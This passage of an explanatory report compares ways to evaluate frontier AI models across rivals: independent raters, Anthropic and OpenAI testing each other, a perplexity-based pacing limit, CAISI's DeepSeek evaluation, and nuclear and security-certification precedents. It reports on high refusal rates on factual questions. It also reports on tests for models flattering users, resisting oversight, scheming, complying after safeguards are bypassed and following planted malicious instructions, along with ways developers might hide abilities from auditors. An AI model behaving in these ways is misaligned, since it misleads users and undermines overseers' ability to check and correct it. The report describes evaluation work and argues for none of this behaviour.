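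| Rater | Who runs it | Who funds it | Where its evidence comes from | What a rival could object to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | A non-profit that campaigns on AI risk | Donors | Public documents and companies' survey answers | The grades partly reflect policy views, and secretive companies are hard to judge |
| AILuminate | A consortium of companies and researchers | Mainly its members | Its own tests of chatbots | Members include companies whose models it grades |
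| METR | A non-profit research organisation | Donors | Its own tests, plus access that developers grant | It depends on that access, and many staff worry about AI risk |

The Future of Life Institute's largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and the institute still gave his company xAI a failing grade in 2026, which is some evidence that old donations do not lead to good grades. The institute's campaigning is a bigger obstacle to trust, because a company with a bad grade can blame the grade on a policy disagreement.

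METR is the most credible of the three as a shared examiner of catastrophic risks. It doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free model access and computing credits. Rivals including Anthropic and OpenAI have let it look inside their companies. But it could not force a company to take part, and it would need many more staff to examine every developer in depth several times a year.

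### When two rivals tested each other

Companies could avoid a common examiner by testing one another's models. Anthropic and OpenAI tried this in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for misbehaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse or resisting oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions and resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, and whether they made up facts or schemed. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other's tests.

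Each company credited the other's models with some strengths. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Even an honest comparison did not produce a ranking, because which behavior is better depends on whether a user prefers no answer or a wrong one.

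Rivals make knowledgeable testers, and each company had a reason to look for faults in the other's models. But each could also retaliate, which might have encouraged them to be fair or to go easy on each other. Each company's tests were also likely to suit its own models, because it had designed them around problems it already knew about. Access was also limited, since neither company showed the other its weights, training data or internal safety decisions.

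Commercial relations made even this much access uncertain. In early August, before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. A neutral examiner would not compete with the companies it tested, so they could give it access that they would not give each other.

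### The dispute over a common measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use one measure, perplexity, to help set common limits on AI development. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence can become relative to people, and they want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, that this had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that shared rules could spread such disadvantages more evenly.

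Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score about 0.7. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting models to gain further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

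The measure is attractive because it does not depend on a list of exam questions that models soon master. But Davidmanheim objects that developers divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 840, a model that splits the passage into 1,200 tokens has a loss per token of 0.70, while one that splits it into 1,400 has a loss per token of 0.60. If the rule prohibited a loss per token below 0.65, only the second model would break it. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a comparison that didn't adjust for this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit.

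A simple solution to this problem is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a shared set of texts for testing every developer.

Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, auditors might have to read the developer's training code and data, and retrain the model to reveal abilities the developer had hidden. Checking a seemingly simple number could therefore require an unusually deep audit.

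Perplexity also misses much of what makes models useful. It measures pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found little difference in OpenAI's figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite the almost three years between them.

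Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts we can assume this holds for the leading closed models, but if it does, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

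Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's reply on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. In Lorica's summary of the reply, a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the time to find better ways to train models. Anthropic proposes tracking progress by measures that include how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents and how a developer divides its computing power.

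Each company has proposed measures that it already collects, and each may sincerely think they are best. The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests, because Pachocki also wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements, but they have not settled who would do the measuring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal left open where to set the first limit, who would check it and what would happen to a developer that broke it. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its faults, but only if a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply.

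A rating body could run several measures and publish them separately, so that a developer would gain less by gaming any one of them. It would still need access to models before their safety training, and Pachocki acknowledged that competitors learn more about OpenAI's position even from published loss figures. This is a reason to give the underlying data to one examiner and publish only whether each developer is below the limit.

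### Joint tests among allies

Governments have taken some steps towards common testing. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members, which do not include China, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

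The network's members test the same model separately and compare their results, but the network does not grade models. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that seemingly small differences in method and in how each team ran the model could affect the scores. Later exercises covered more languages, and then AI agents, including whether agents leaked private data or assisted with fraud and cyberattacks.

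These exercises are valuable because they let countries check each other's results. If British and Singaporean testers get different scores from the same model, they can compare their settings to find out why. This is much harder with a closed model than with one whose weights anyone can download, because the developer of a closed model may allow only its own government to test it before release.

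The members are mostly friendly governments with similar aims. Their cooperation shows that national testers can agree on methods, but not that they would accept an unwelcome verdict from a rival.

### American verdicts on Chinese models

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek is an example of one rival grading another. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American ones and found the DeepSeek models worse in performance, cost and security. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions an attacker had planted in their task.

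DeepSeek had published its own safety tests in *Nature* less than two weeks earlier. It described the R1 model's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, and said its separate filtering system made R1 much safer. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because CAISI used newer American models for comparison and ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, without the filters used on DeepSeek's service. That choice was reasonable, since anyone who downloads the weights can also leave out the filters, but CAISI's results do not show what every DeepSeek customer would experience.

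Eric Hartford, a developer who modifies open models to remove their refusals, replied that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat without finding any hidden malicious code. His criticism fits the publicity better than the measurements. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to declare that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A tester that reports to an official who promotes one side's products will struggle to convince the other side, even if its measurements are accurate.

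The choice of tests was also one-sided. CAISI measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so much more often. That is useful to know, but CAISI had no similar test for American government narratives. A Chinese rating body could easily test for American narratives and leave out Chinese ones.

Chinese organisations run their own tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, has published safety benchmarks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested leading models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, monitors similar risks in both Chinese and Western models. In 2025 several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes.

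Chinese law also requires a security assessment before many generative AI services reach the public. The technical standard for the assessment calls for at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Some of these concern political content that American developers would consider legitimate speech. An American company would be as unwilling to accept a Chinese safety grade that included such questions as DeepSeek would be to accept the American test of political narratives.

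The United States and China could agree more easily on a narrow list of dangers that both governments fear, such as help with biological weapons. But governments keep their tests for those dangers secret. The June 2026 executive order, for example, uses classified measurements of hacking ability. If the NSA announced that a Chinese model had failed a secret test, China could not tell whether the model was dangerous or the announcement was political. American officials would be in the same position if China's security services said an American model had failed.

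### What nuclear inspectors can count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities in countries that are often hostile to one another. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors count and weigh it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal traces of uranium or plutonium. Laboratories in several countries can analyse the samples, so a state doesn't have to trust just one.

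The International Atomic Energy Agency has a physical quantity to look for. It treats about 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, allowing for production losses. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, so inspectors need cameras and seals as well as accounts.

Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked the sites that states had declared, and it missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Many states later agreed to an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Inspections worked better in North Korea in 1992, when samples contradicted the government's account of its plutonium. North Korea then refused further access, and in 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could detect the problem and report it to the United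 Nations Security Council, but could not make North Korea comply.

Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but AI has no equivalent unit for them to measure. A developer can copy a model's weights in minutes without leaving a physical trace, and can make the model more capable without more material. Counting advanced chips and measuring the electricity that data centres use would help inspectors find large training runs, but they would have much more trouble telling whether a developer had used a permitted number of chips to train a dangerous model. The perplexity proposal tries to supply the missing unit, but inspectors would have to rely on the developer's honesty, which they don't have to do when they weigh plutonium.

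Under the treaty, states also received help with civilian nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Those five do not face the same compulsory inspections. The United States and China accept inspections only at civilian sites they have offered, and both can veto action in the Security Council. The agency is therefore a poor precedent for inspecting the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

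### Certificates that cross borders

The Common Criteria are a set of international standards for checking the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. A vendor writes down what its product is supposed to protect against and pays an approved laboratory to examine it. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. More than 30 countries have agreed to recognise these certificates, so a vendor does not need a new examination for each country. India and Pakistan belong to the agreement, but China does not.

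Countries in this system agree on the method, and experts from other members periodically check how each national authority works, so no single body has to examine everyone. This is probably the most realistic model for AI testing among allies. The international network's exercises could become its technical basis once members agree on what counts as a good result.

The members have been less willing to rely on one another's examinations when those examinations go deeper. Since 2014 they have generally had to recognise one another's certificates only at the lower levels of assurance, or for product types with jointly written requirements. Governments can also make their own checks for national security.

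Examiners can also miss a serious flaw in a product they certify. In 2017, researchers showed that attackers could work out the secret keys produced by software on some Infineon security chips. Germany's security authority had certified the product after examiners checked it in considerable depth, but they had not caught the weakness in how it generated keys. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and Estonia had to suspend their digital certificates.

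AI models would be harder to certify than smart cards. A smart card's software may stay the same for years, but many frontier models would be replaced before a year-long examination ended. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. For an AI certificate, that could mean an expiry date and new tests after every major change. Vendors of secure chips also know which attacks their products must resist, but nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model might do.

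### The British centre that examined Huawei

In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, opened a centre in Banbury, England, where specialists examined the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, but they held British security clearances and Britain's intelligence services supervised their work. From 2014, an oversight board led by a senior official published annual reports, and an accounting firm checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

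The centre became credible by publishing findings that hurt Huawei, which paid for it. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks to British networks. A year later it reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. British officials also said they did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects. If the centre had only wanted to please Britain's allies, there would have been little reason to say this.

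One of the biggest difficulties at Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre is directly relevant to AI. Staff could read Huawei's source code, but for years they could not confirm that it produced the software running in British networks, because Huawei's process for building the software was too inconsistent. A review that found no problems in the code would therefore have proved little about the equipment.

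Inspectors could compare hashes to check whether two copies of a model's weights were identical. But they would need access to the developer's servers to see which copy customers were using and what filters, tools and instructions came with it. They also cannot read a model's weights as they would read source code. Even a match would show only that the developer was running the model the inspectors had tested.

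An American or Chinese developer might accept a similar centre to enter a foreign market. The host government would get deep access and could vet the staff, while the developer kept its secrets in one secure building. But the developer would have to trust the host's intelligence services not to steal the model or keep the flaws they found for their own use. Frontier weights are far more valuable to copy than a telephone switch, so many developers would probably refuse.

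The centre did not keep the British market open to Huawei. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could no longer be confident about the security of future equipment made with substitute parts. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove the rest by 2027. A foreign AI developer considering such a centre would have to weigh the drawbacks of opening its systems against the chance that a later dispute between governments would close the market anyway.
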